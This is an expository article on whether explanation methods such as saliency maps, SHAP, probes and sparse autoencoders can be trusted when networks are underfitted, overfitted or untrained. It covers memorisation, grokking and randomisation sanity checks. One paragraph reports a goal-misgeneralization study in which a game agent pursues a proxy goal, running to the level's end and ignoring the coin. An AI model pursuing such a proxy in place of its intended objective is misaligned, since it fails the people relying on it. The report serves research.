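# Whether explanations of poorly trained neural networks can be trusted

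## What an explanation of a network describes

Explanation methods for neural networks produce something a person can inspect, such as a heatmap over an image, a ranking of input features or a list of concepts. Engineers use them to look for faults in a network, and scientists use them to learn about whatever the network predicts, such as a disease or a crop yield. The methods run on any network, including one that has learned nothing, and the explanation of a poorly trained network can look much like that of a well-trained one. How far anyone can trust an explanation therefore depends on both the method and how well the network was trained.

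### Training and fit

A neural network is a function that passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of numbers, the weights, adds a further set of numbers, the biases, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a network of $m$ layers as

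$$f(x) = W^m\phi(W^{m-1}\phi(\dots\phi(W^1x+b^1)\dots)+b^{m-1})+b^m$$

where $x$ is the input, $W^l$ and $b^l$ are the weights and biases of layer $l$, and $\phi$ is the non-linear function. In an image classifier, $x$ is the list of pixel values and $f(x)$ holds one score for each class. The weights start out as random numbers. A network in that state is an untrained network, and it already produces a score for every image.

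Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of labelled examples. Back-propagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, and the training program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this many times. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes for 70 passes through the whole set, which took about 12 days on one graphics card. The features in the lower layers settled within a few passes, while those in the upper layers needed 40 to 50. If training had stopped after ten passes, the upper layers would have been only half-formed.

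A low loss on the training examples does not show that the network has found a pattern, because a large network can memorise the examples. The usual test is held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on data not used for training or choosing the model. If someone tries fifty models on the same test data and keeps the best, its score will be partly luck. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, therefore ask for an extra round of data splitting whenever analysts select or tune a model.

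Comparing a network's error on its training data with its error on held-out data distinguishes two kinds of poor fit. An underfitted network has high error on both because it has not captured the pattern, through too little training or too simple a form. An overfitted network has low error on the training data but much higher error on new data because it has fitted accidents of the sample. Suppose a network sorts scans into "tumour" and "no tumour", with equal numbers of each, and gets 50% of held-out scans right, which is no better than chance. If it also gets about 50% of its training scans right, it has underfitted. If it gets nearly all of them right, it has overfitted by memorising them. Neither error rate shows how well a network could have done on the task because, as Molnar and colleagues point out, the lowest achievable error is unknown for most practical problems.

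### Kinds of explanation

Most of the heatmaps in this field are feature attributions. A feature attribution method takes a network and one input with $d$ features, and returns $d$ scores, each measuring how much one feature contributed to the prediction. For an image, the scores form a heatmap over the pixels, called a saliency map. Wang and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't determine the scores, because one prediction is compatible with infinitely many sets of $d$ scores. Each method adds its own rules to pick one set, so two methods can give different maps for the same prediction.

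**Gradient saliency.** The input is a network, an image $I_0$ and a class $c$. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the case where the class score is a linear function of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w^TI + b$, so that the size of each element of $w$ gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, with

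$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The map shows the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel (the largest of the three values, for a colour image). A tiny change to a bright pixel would change the class score a lot.

**Grad-CAM.** The method in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) needs the same three things but works at the last convolutional layer. This layer consists of many small grids, called channels, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each channel $A^k$ to get a weight $\alpha_k^c$, takes the weighted sum of the channels, and sets negative values to zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k)$. The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells in two of the paper's networks, which software enlarges to cover the image.

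**Perturbation methods** change the input and record what happens to the output. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and mapped the probability of the correct class for each position of the square. LIME hides different combinations of image patches and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives SHAP from game theory. In SHAP, the features become known one at a time, and a feature's score is the change in the expected prediction when it becomes known, averaged over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction for this input and its average prediction.

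**Feature visualisation** takes a network and one of its units as input, without a real image. As *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes it, an optimiser starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation, producing a synthetic picture. Without constraints, the result is high-frequency static, so practitioners add constraints ranging from a little blurring to a full statistical model of natural images. The strongest constraints give the most lifelike pictures, but then it can be hard to tell which parts come from the network and which from the constraint.

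A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a layer's activations, and its result is an accuracy figure. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) used linear classifiers as probes and left the network itself unchanged. High accuracy shows that the information is easy to read from the activations, but not that the network uses it or that training put it there. On handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random.

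**Sparse autoencoders.** A single unit often responds to a mixture of things. *Feature Visualization* shows one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers label each item by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

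None of these procedures uses the network's accuracy. A gradient exists whatever the weights are, and covering part of an image with a grey square will change the output of a random function too. Plotting software often makes the problem worse by rescaling a heatmap so that its largest value appears brightest, however small that value is. Molnar and colleagues note that one can apply an interpretation method to a model regardless of its performance on test data, and that the method gives no sign when something is wrong.

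### The model and the data

In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish two uses of these outputs, model audit and scientific inference. An auditor wants to know how the model behaves, including on odd inputs that would never occur, and checks it with suspicion against some standard. A scientist wants to learn about the phenomenon behind the data and has to trust the model to some extent, because it is supposed to contain something the scientist does not yet know. In their view, the scientist should start to rely on a model only after several rounds of auditing and improvement.

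The auditor cares about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the network computes. The scientist needs faithfulness too, but it is not enough. If the model is bad, a faithful explanation describes the model correctly but misleads about the data, and an unfaithful explanation misleads about both.

In older statistical models, a single number could describe both the model and what it was modeling. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a researcher who studies how pupils' grades in Portuguese relate to their grades in mathematics. A linear model yields a coefficient of 0.77, so an extra point in Portuguese is associated with about three quarters of a point more in mathematics. That coefficient describes the model and, if the model is good, the pupils too. The researcher then trains a three-layer network on all the available information about the pupils, and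 the mean squared error on test data drops from 16.0 to 8.9. But no individual weight in the network corresponds to anything about pupils. To learn how the grades are related, the researcher has to analyze the network as a whole, for example by averaging its predictions over all pupils with a given Portuguese grade.

How good is that answer? Let $m$ be the best possible predictor, which for squared error is the true average outcome given everything known about the pupil, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$. Let $\hat m$ be the trained network, and $g$ the procedure that extracts the answer, here the averaging. Applied to $m$, the procedure gives the truth. Applied to $\hat m$, it gives something that differs from the truth by

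$$\mathrm{ME}[\hat m] = d\big(g(m),\, g(\hat m)\big)$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. Freiesleben and colleagues call this the model error, and keep it apart from the estimation error that comes from averaging over a limited number of pupils. They require $g$ to be continuous, so that a network close to the best predictor gives an answer close to the truth. For a network far from the best predictor there is no such guarantee, and this is the basic reason why accuracy bears on explanation at all. In the grades example most of the uncertainty came from model error, and it was widest for Portuguese grades below 8 or above 17.

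The choice between explaining the model and explaining the data also arises within a single method. Computing a SHAP score requires filling in values for the features that are not yet known. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two ways to do this. The "interventional" option ignores the known features when filling in the rest, which gives a score of zero to any feature the model does not use. The "observational" option uses values that tend to occur alongside the known ones, which spreads credit among correlated features. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index received no importance from the interventional scores but some from the observational scores, because it correlates with features the model does use.

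Each type of score did better at a different task. People refused a loan need to know which features affected the lender's model, and changing features in the order of the interventional scores cut their predicted risk of default much faster. In a search for genes that affect the response to a drug, where the researchers had simulated the response from 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational scores recovered more of the 40. Still, "true to the data" slightly overstates what observational scores offer. They are averages of the model's output, so if the model has learned nothing about mortality, spreading credit over correlated features will not add that knowledge.

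The features a model relies on can differ from those that are informative in the data. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) observe in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that a model may predict well from only some of the informative features, in which case a faithful attribution leaves out things that matter in the world. A model may also rely on features that carry no information, a form of overfitting that Molnar and colleagues reproduce in simulated regressions. A faithful attribution will correctly show this reliance, but a scientist who takes it as a finding about the world will be wrong.

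### Predictive and descriptive accuracy

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, name the two sources of error separately. Predictive accuracy is how well the model approximates the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation method captures the relationships the model has learned, which is close to what others call faithfulness. (A third criterion, relevancy, is whether the result is useful to its audience.) A network's predictive accuracy is fixed once training ends, so a better method of explaining it afterwards, such as a better heatmap method, can improve only descriptive accuracy.

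Their notion of predictive accuracy covers more than average error, since error may be much higher for one class than for the others. They also advise against interpreting a model that changes dramatically when trained on slightly less of the data. They do not set a threshold for accuracy. Where it is not very high, they think an interpretation may still be useful if someone checks it independently, for example with a further experiment. They also accept that descriptive accuracy can matter more than predictive accuracy in an audit, such as a test for unfair treatment. This seems right, since an auditor is looking for biased or broken models.

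Even here, the distinction between the two goals took time to settle. The 2019 text defines interpretable machine learning as extracting knowledge about relationships in data. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, also include relationships "learned by the model". The two accuracies may not be independent either, and *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (2020) set out to measure how far the first affects the second. *Interpretable machine learning methods for predictions in systems biology from omics data*, a review of methods for biological data, adds that the raw data and their preprocessing must be sound, because a model can only be accurate about the data it gets.

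Suppose that the tumour classifier gets 50% of held-out scans right, and that its tumour score is no higher for patients with tumours than for those without. A doctor gives it a scan, it returns "tumour", and gradient saliency produces a heatmap with a bright patch near the edge of one lung. If the map is faithful, an engineer can learn from it that the score is sensitive to that patch, perhaps because a hospital's text label sits there. A doctor who takes the patch for a sign of disease is mistaken, since the score is unrelated to disease. If the map is unfaithful and merely follows the outlines in the scan, as some maps do even for networks with random weights, the engineer is mistaken too. The patch might still fall on a real tumour, because tumours can have sharp outlines, and the map would then look most convincing. The held-out accuracy is enough to dismiss the doctor's reading, but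 it has no bearing on the engineer's, which needs a different test, such as altering the patch slightly to see whether the score changes.

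## How underfitting and overfitting distort explanations

A faithful explanation of a bad model can mislead people about the data. Linear regression shows this because its coefficients describe completely and exactly what the model computes, so if they lead someone to a false conclusion about the world, the problem is the model's fit.

### A regression on pure noise

Suppose a researcher measures 40 features of each of 50 patients, along with an outcome to predict. In fact the features have nothing to do with the outcome or with each other. Every value is an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The researcher fits a linear model with no intercept (constant term) by least squares, which gives the coefficients

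$$\hat\beta = (X^TX)^{-1}X^Ty$$

where $X$ is the 50-by-40 table of features and $y$ is the list of 50 outcomes. The true coefficients are all zero.

In a sample this small, each feature correlates with the outcome by chance, typically by about 0.14, positive or negative. Least squares combines all 40 of these chance correlations. Geometrically, it projects the vector of 50 outcomes onto the 40-dimensional space that the features span. On average, 40/50 of a random vector's squared length lies in that space. The expected training $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that the model accounts for, is therefore 0.8, a value most researchers would consider good.

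For a given table $X$, the covariance of the coefficients is $(X^TX)^{-1}$. With $n$ samples and $p$ normally distributed features, this matrix averages $I/(n-p-1)$. Here $n=50$ and $p=40$, so each coefficient has a variance of 1/9 and a standard deviation of 1/3. The largest of the 40 will usually be around 0.8 in absolute value, and a bar chart of the coefficients will make some features look clearly more important than others.

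For a new patient, the prediction has no connection with the outcome. The expected squared error is the variance of the outcome plus the variance of the prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - x^T\hat\beta)^2\big] = 1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1} = 1 + \frac{40}{9} \approx 5.4$$

Always predicting zero would give an error of 1, so the model is much worse than no model.

Now suppose the researcher explains the model. Raising the top feature by one unit changes the prediction by 0.8, and the SHAP score of a feature is here its coefficient times its value. Both explanations are exactly true of the model, but the feature ranking describes only these 50 patients. Another 50 would produce an unrelated ranking.

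With 500 patients, the standard deviation of the coefficients falls to about 0.05 and the test error to 1.09. With 50 patients and 48 features, the test error rises to 49. *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020) shows the same sharp rise in simulated regressions as the number of parameters approaches the number of samples. In some models the error falls again when the parameters far outnumber the samples, so counting parameters can't replace testing on new data.

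### Two simulations

The regression on noise overfits. Molnar and colleagues put underfitting and overfitting side by side in a simulation where they knew the truth. They drew three features from a uniform distribution and generated the outcome as

$$Y = X_1^2 + X_2 - 5X_1X_2 + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and the third feature plays no part. They then fitted a linear model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a support vector machine, which can fit smooth curves. To explain each model they used partial dependence plots. Such a plot sets one feature to the same value in every row of the data, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. Applied to the true formula, the procedure gives a parabola for $X_1$ and a straight line for $X_2$.

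The linear model had high error on both training and test data, and its plots could only be straight lines. How misleading these lines are depends on the range of the data. If the features were spread evenly around zero, the best straight line for $X_1$ would be flat, so $X_1$ would appear to have no effect. The random forest had low training error but much higher test error, and its curves were jagged, especially at the ends of each feature's range. The support vector machine had low error on both sets and came closest to the true curves.

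The underfitted model gave a cleaner plot than the overfitted one, so a clean plot is not evidence of a good fit. Even a well-fitted model's plot can be incomplete. If the features average zero, the term $-5X_1X_2$ cancels out of the true curves too, so no partial dependence plot of a single feature will show it.

Their other simulation resembles the regression on noise. They generated 20 features and an outcome independent of all of them, then fitted a boosted-tree model, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The best possible model would always predict the average outcome, but with little training data, the boosted trees overfitted.

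Molnar and colleagues measured feature importance in two ways. The average size of the SHAP scores showed that the model relied on several features. Permutation importance, which measures how much the error rises when one feature's values are shuffled among the rows, was about zero for every feature on test data.

The two results are consistent because SHAP measures how much a feature moves the prediction, while permutation importance on test data measures how much the feature improves the prediction's accuracy. In the regression on noise, a feature with a coefficient of 0.8 moves the prediction by about 0.64 on average. Shuffling it among new patients leaves the expected error unchanged, because the feature is unrelated to the outcome both before and after the shuffle. Someone auditing the model needs the SHAP value, but a scientist who wants to know what predicts the outcome should start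 from permutation importance.

The result depends on permuting the feature in test data. Shuffling the same feature among the 50 training patients would raise the average squared error from about 0.2 to about 1.5, making the feature look indispensable. Even on test data, an importance of zero shows only that this model gains nothing from the feature. The underfitted linear model with a flat line for $X_1$ would also give $X_1$ an importance of zero, although $X_1$ matters.

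### Memorised labels

Neural networks can overfit more completely than the regression did. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) replaced every label in CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, and trained ordinary image classifiers on the result without changing any training settings. One network with 1.6 million weights matched 100% of the random training labels but got 9.78% of the test images right, where guessing gives 10%. When trained on the true labels, the same network also matched 100% of the training labels and got 85.75% of the test images right.

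The result held on the larger ImageNet dataset, where a network matched 95.20% of the random labels on over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks could also fit labels attached to images of random pixels. Regularisation, a set of techniques meant to discourage overfitting, did not reliably prevent this. The ImageNet network still matched about 90% of the random labels with regularisation, although one smaller network failed to fit random labels under weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can reproduce any labels on $n$ examples with $d$ features. For the 50 patients with 40 features, 140 weights would be enough to fit noise perfectly.

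These networks have low training error with both true and random labels, and only the test error differs. Classical theory would predict a different outcome. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the networks were limited to simple functions, they would fail to fit the random labels, and the problem would show up as high training error.

A faithful explanation of a network trained on shuffled labels would mostly describe how the network tells one training image from another, though whether a saliency map reveals this depends on the method. Some direct evidence comes from very small networks. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained toy models that had to represent more features than they had neurons in their hidden layer. The models stored features when they had plenty of data, but stored individual training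 examples when they had little. In the models trained on little data, the arrangement of the features looked messy, while the arrangement of the examples was often clean. Someone who searched such a model for general concepts would be looking for the wrong kind of thing. An independent follow-up, *More findings on memorization and double descent*, replicated part of this work.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained on shuffled labels still learn properties of the images themselves. Training on random labels first sometimes helped a network that then learned real labels on new images, but it sometimes hurt because the network's later layers had specialised. An explanation of an early layer could therefore be informative about images even if the network's classifications are worthless.

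### Networks that memorise before they generalise

Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, so the networks were learning the remaining pattern while memorising the random labels. Researchers have since analysed the internals of small networks that contain both a rule and memorised answers.

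The usual task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 113-hour clock, 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got every training sum right but nearly every other sum wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose quite suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

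Nanda and colleagues first worked out what the finished network does. It turns each number into a position on a circle, using five different frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It then adds the two rotations, and scores each possible answer $c$ by a weighted sum of terms

$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Each of these terms is largest when $c$ is the right answer, and the terms tend to cancel for other values of $c$. Sums of these terms account for 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. To test faithfulness, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the output. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) checked for the same computation in networks trained with several learning rules and found that these networks also depended on a set of leading frequencies.

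Nanda and colleagues then computed two losses for each saved copy of the network from earlier in training. The "restricted loss" uses only the five frequencies, and the "excluded loss", measured on the training data, uses everything else. The excluded loss should be high if the network relies on the rule and low if it relies on memorised answers.

For the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell with the training loss, so the network was memorising and not using the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, training and test loss hardly moved. But the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss started to fall, which means the network was gradually switching from memorised answers to the rule. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution, and the test loss suddenly dropped. Until then, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) puts it,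 "noise" from the memorised solution had hampered the general one.

At pass 9,000, held-out accuracy was still poor although the right algorithm was largely in place, so anyone who dismissed the network on its accuracy would have missed the algorithm. But Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to look for only because they had studied the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that researchers typically derive the measure at the end of training and then apply it to earlier points in training. The memorised part is also much harder to explain than the rule. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) states that its authors do not understand the algorithm behind the memorisation.

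Two experiments from 2026 recovered the rule from networks that had never generalised well. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer to add on a 97-hour clock. With 30% of the training labels wrong, the networks averaged 0.40% on held-out sums, which is below chance. Swaroop found the dominant frequency in each neuron's weights and the phase (horizontal shift) of each wave, then replaced the weights with ideal waves of the same frequency and phase. The rebuilt networks got 95.8% right. Applying the procedure to random weights gave only chance accuracy, so the information came from the trained networks. With clean labels, this information was already present when a network had just memorised its training set, and rebuilding the network at that point raised its held-out accuracy from zero to 85%.

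In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks on the 113-hour clock task with up to 80% of the labels wrong. When they kept only each neuron's dominant frequency, test accuracy was near-perfect, and the frequencies they removed held most of the memorised errors. A more general method, which sorts whole neurons into one group for the rule and another for memorisation, helped much less because the same neurons are involved in both.

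These results qualify Nanda and colleagues' picture of a memorising stage in which the rule plays no part. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the memorised solution as a perturbed version of the final one, in which many frequencies grow together in each neuron until weight decay prunes all but the strongest. The difference may come from the type of network, or from the fact that Nanda and colleagues looked for the frequencies in the outputs and the later studies looked in the weights, where a rule can be present but too faint to affect the answers.

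So a network with very low accuracy can contain the true rule behind its data, and the right analysis can extract that rule, unless all the labels are random and there is no rule to find. But it is hard to know which analysis is right. Swaroop looked for waves because earlier work had found them in well-trained networks, and could confirm the result because the rules of addition are known. When Swaroop used a different non-linear function, tanh, the trained networks got 99.6% of held-out sums right, but the rebuilt ones got 0.8%. The trained networks had learned the task, but the extraction failed because they combine their waves in a slightly different way. A scientist studying an unknown disease doesn't know what form the answer should take and can't check it, so would have no reason to prefer the real rule to the memorised noise around it.

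### Training variety and interpretable features

Most tasks, unlike modular addition, have no exact answer. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a network trained on one such task, the video game CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and saws to reach a coin. Software generates the levels at random, so researchers can choose how many different ones the network trains on. The network receives an image of the screen and outputs an action and an estimate of its chance of success.

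Hilton and colleagues used attribution to find which parts of a middle layer raised or lowered this estimate, and grouped them into eight features per network. In a network trained on unlimited random levels, the features matched objects such as coins, saws and enemies. The researchers confirmed some of this by editing the weights. Removing the saw feature raised the share of levels lost to saws from 0.37% to 12.76% and hardly changed other failures. Making the saws invisible raised it to 32.20%, so the network must also detect saws in some way the feature does not capture.

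In a network trained on only 100 levels, by contrast, the estimate of success climbed smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how long the level lasted, and the features picked out irrelevant objects in the background. Hilton and colleagues measured the effect of the number of training levels by training two networks at each of seven level counts. Two researchers then judged what share of each network's features were interpretable, without seeing how many levels it had trained on. The table shows results averaged over both networks and, for the ratings, both researchers.

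| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels | Features rated interpretable (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 20% (4–53%) |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67.3% | 13% (6–23%) |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% (10–21%) |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 35% (24–45%) |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% (54–90%) |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 85% (75–90%) |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% (70–96%) |

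Success on the training levels is nearly the same in every row, so it doesn't reflect the change. Success on new levels and interpretability generally rise together, but from 100 to 1,000 training levels the networks got better at new levels without becoming easier to interpret. The ratings are also noisy. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75%.

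Hilton and colleagues propose a "diversity hypothesis" that a network usually develops features people can interpret when its training data vary a lot, but not when they vary little. The data must vary at the same level as the features, whether that is simple visual patterns, whole objects or the rules of a game. In the game CoinRun, the layout of objects varies, and the layer that detects objects has interpretable features. The basic visual patterns and the rules hardly vary, and the layers below and above are hard to interpret. Hilton and colleagues suggest that this is because training does not push a network to learn general features when memorised ones are enough.

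They call the hypothesis "highly unproven" and list several flaws in the test. The raters could sometimes guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the success estimate, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Another result fits the hypothesis badly. Feature visualisation gave only shapeless clouds of colour beyond the first layer, and retraining the network with randomly generated graphics did not help, even though it made the images more varied.

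The measure can also give faithful explanations low scores. The raters scored a feature partly on whether its effect made sense, and marked it down for relying on background objects. But if a network uses the background to recognise a level it has memorised, an attribution that highlights the background is faithful. A low score can therefore mean that the network learned the wrong thing rather than that the explanation failed. Some of the link between generalisation and interpretability follows from how the raters defined interpretability.

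Later work supports parts of the hypothesis. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) found that the gap between training and test performance in several other games almost vanished at around 1,000 training levels, but this result concerns only generalisation. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) comes closer to testing the hypothesis because it uses synthetic data in which the correct features are known. Making the training environments more different raised the accuracy of feature selection from 0.20 to 1.00, while using ten times as many samples raised it from 0.70 to 1.00. In language models, *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that two models trained to show the same odd behaviour equally strongly could differ a lot in how easily interpretability tools revealed it, depending on how the training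 data had been produced. The experiment did not measure variety in the training data, but it suggests that training data affect interpretability in ways that performance does not capture.

Training on many levels is also not enough if they all share the same coincidental feature. In standard CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a network trained on these levels runs to the end and typically ignores a coin placed in the middle. Testing on new levels from the same generator would never reveal this, because the coin is at the end of those too. When the researchers varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level, the network learned to find it anywhere.

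## Why untrained networks can produce convincing heatmaps

An untrained network has learned nothing about images, so a recognisable shape in its heatmap must come from the image, the network's architecture or the explanation method. These also influence the heatmaps of trained networks, but their effects are harder to notice there because the shape could also reflect something the network learned.

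### Outlines from the image and from convolution

Some methods multiply the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's own value. "Gradient × input" does only this. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, compares the image $x$ with a baseline $x'$, usually an all-black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

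Suppose the weights are random and the gradient is pure noise. For a white digit on a black background, integrated gradients still produces a map that is blank outside the digit, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every background pixel. The noise shows only inside the strokes, so the map looks like a speckled but legible digit. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) report that nearly 80% of a typical image in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, is black.

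Outlines can appear without this multiplication too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, analysed about the smallest convolutional network possible. It slides one 3-by-3 filter $w$ over the image, sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function) and adds up the rest to give a single output $S$. The gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

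where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly lit area, the filter's result is the brightness times the sum of its nine weights. The neighbouring positions are therefore all on or all off, and the gradient has the same value in every such area, however bright. Near an edge some positions are on and others off, which gives a different value, so a random filter is enough to draw the outlines of the objects in a photograph.

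This map is faithful because the random network's output does respond differently at edges, but the network did not learn this response. Adebayo and colleagues describe the architecture as a prior, a tendency that exists before any training. They cite work in which a network that started with random weights could remove noise from the only image it saw. They write that people may learn something about this prior from an explanation, but that the explanation is useful only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

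### Rules that rebuild the image

Guided backpropagation produces much cleaner pictures than the plain gradient and differs from it in one step. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient at a ReLU wherever the unit was inactive. Guided backpropagation also discards all negative gradient values at each ReLU. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) derives the effect of this extra step in a network with random weights.

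Their network has one convolutional layer with many random filters, followed by an output layer with random weights. Take a small patch $y$ of the image. Back-propagation writes into that patch a weighted sum of the filters that were active there, meaning those with $w^Ty > 0$. The weights in the sum are the output weights. For the plain gradient, about half of these are negative, the filters cancel, and what is left is noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive ones. All the active filters point to the same side as $y$, so their sideways components cancel and their average points along $y$ itself:

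$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,\mathbf{1}[w^Ty>0]\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of the random weights. Each patch of the map is therefore approximately a rescaled copy of the same patch of the image, and together the patches form the picture. The class being explained drops out of the calculation.

The number of random filters needed to recover the image depends on the size of the patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that a 3-by-3 patch with three colours needs at most about a thousand for an error below 0.1. In their tests, 256 random filters of 7 by 7 pixels produced a recognisable image of a tabby cat. A network without local connections, in which each of 4,096 hidden units was connected to the whole photograph, produced only noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a photograph shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, its image was worse than that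 of a convolutional network with 64 filters. Zeiler and Fergus's older method, DeconvNet, also produced noise at first, but it started to recover the image once the network included max-pooling, a common layer that keeps only the largest value in each small window.

In VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the photograph when the weights were random. Training removed much of the background, because the trained filters respond only to some kinds of patch. Nie and colleagues found that this filtering happens in the convolutional layers. Training the final, fully connected layers made almost no difference, although these layers turn the detected patterns into a class. The researchers also changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. This changed the plain gradient map a lot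 but hardly affected the guided backpropagation map.

A related failure affects layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that distribute the class score backward through the network. Each unit receives a share of the score, called its relevance, and divides it among the units that fed it. One common rule counts only positive contributions. Suppose that in every layer, unit A passes 60% of its relevance to A in the layer below and 40% to B, while unit B passes 30% to A and 70% to B. After four layers, A holds 43.3% of the relevance if it all started at A, and 42.5% if it all started at B. The result barely depends on the starting point, so if the two starting points represented different classes, their explanations would be nearly the same.

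In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and colleagues (2020) proved that this happens under fairly general conditions. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices converges to a rank-one matrix, $C = c\gamma^T$. Multiplying any vector $v$ by this matrix gives $c(\gamma^Tv)$, a multiple of $c$. The upper layers can then change only the map's scale or sign, and plotting software removes the scale.

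Sixt and colleagues checked this on VGG-16 and on ResNet-50, a deeper classifier, by feeding random relevance values into the top of each network. For nearly all the modified rules they tested, the results had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 by the first layers. On one photograph, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical. DeepLIFT was the only modified rule that did not converge, because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When they removed this mixing, it converged too. Plain gradients, Grad-CAM and methods that only perturb the input don't have this problem.

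### The randomisation tests

Researchers can't derive a theorem for every method, but they can test each one on a network whose learning they have destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues motivated this test with an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a network or training data. Its output looked strikingly similar to several saliency maps of a trained classifier and often fell on features that seemed relevant to the predicted class. When they set everything in a photograph to zero except its edges, the guided backpropagation maps still looked much the same. People who already know that a picture shows a bird will readily accept the bird's outline as the reason for the classification.

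In the weight-randomisation test, they compared a trained network's map with the map from a copy of the network with random weights. They randomised the copy from the top down, starting with the layer that outputs the class scores, and made a new map at each stage. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others alone, and repeated the tests on two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing.

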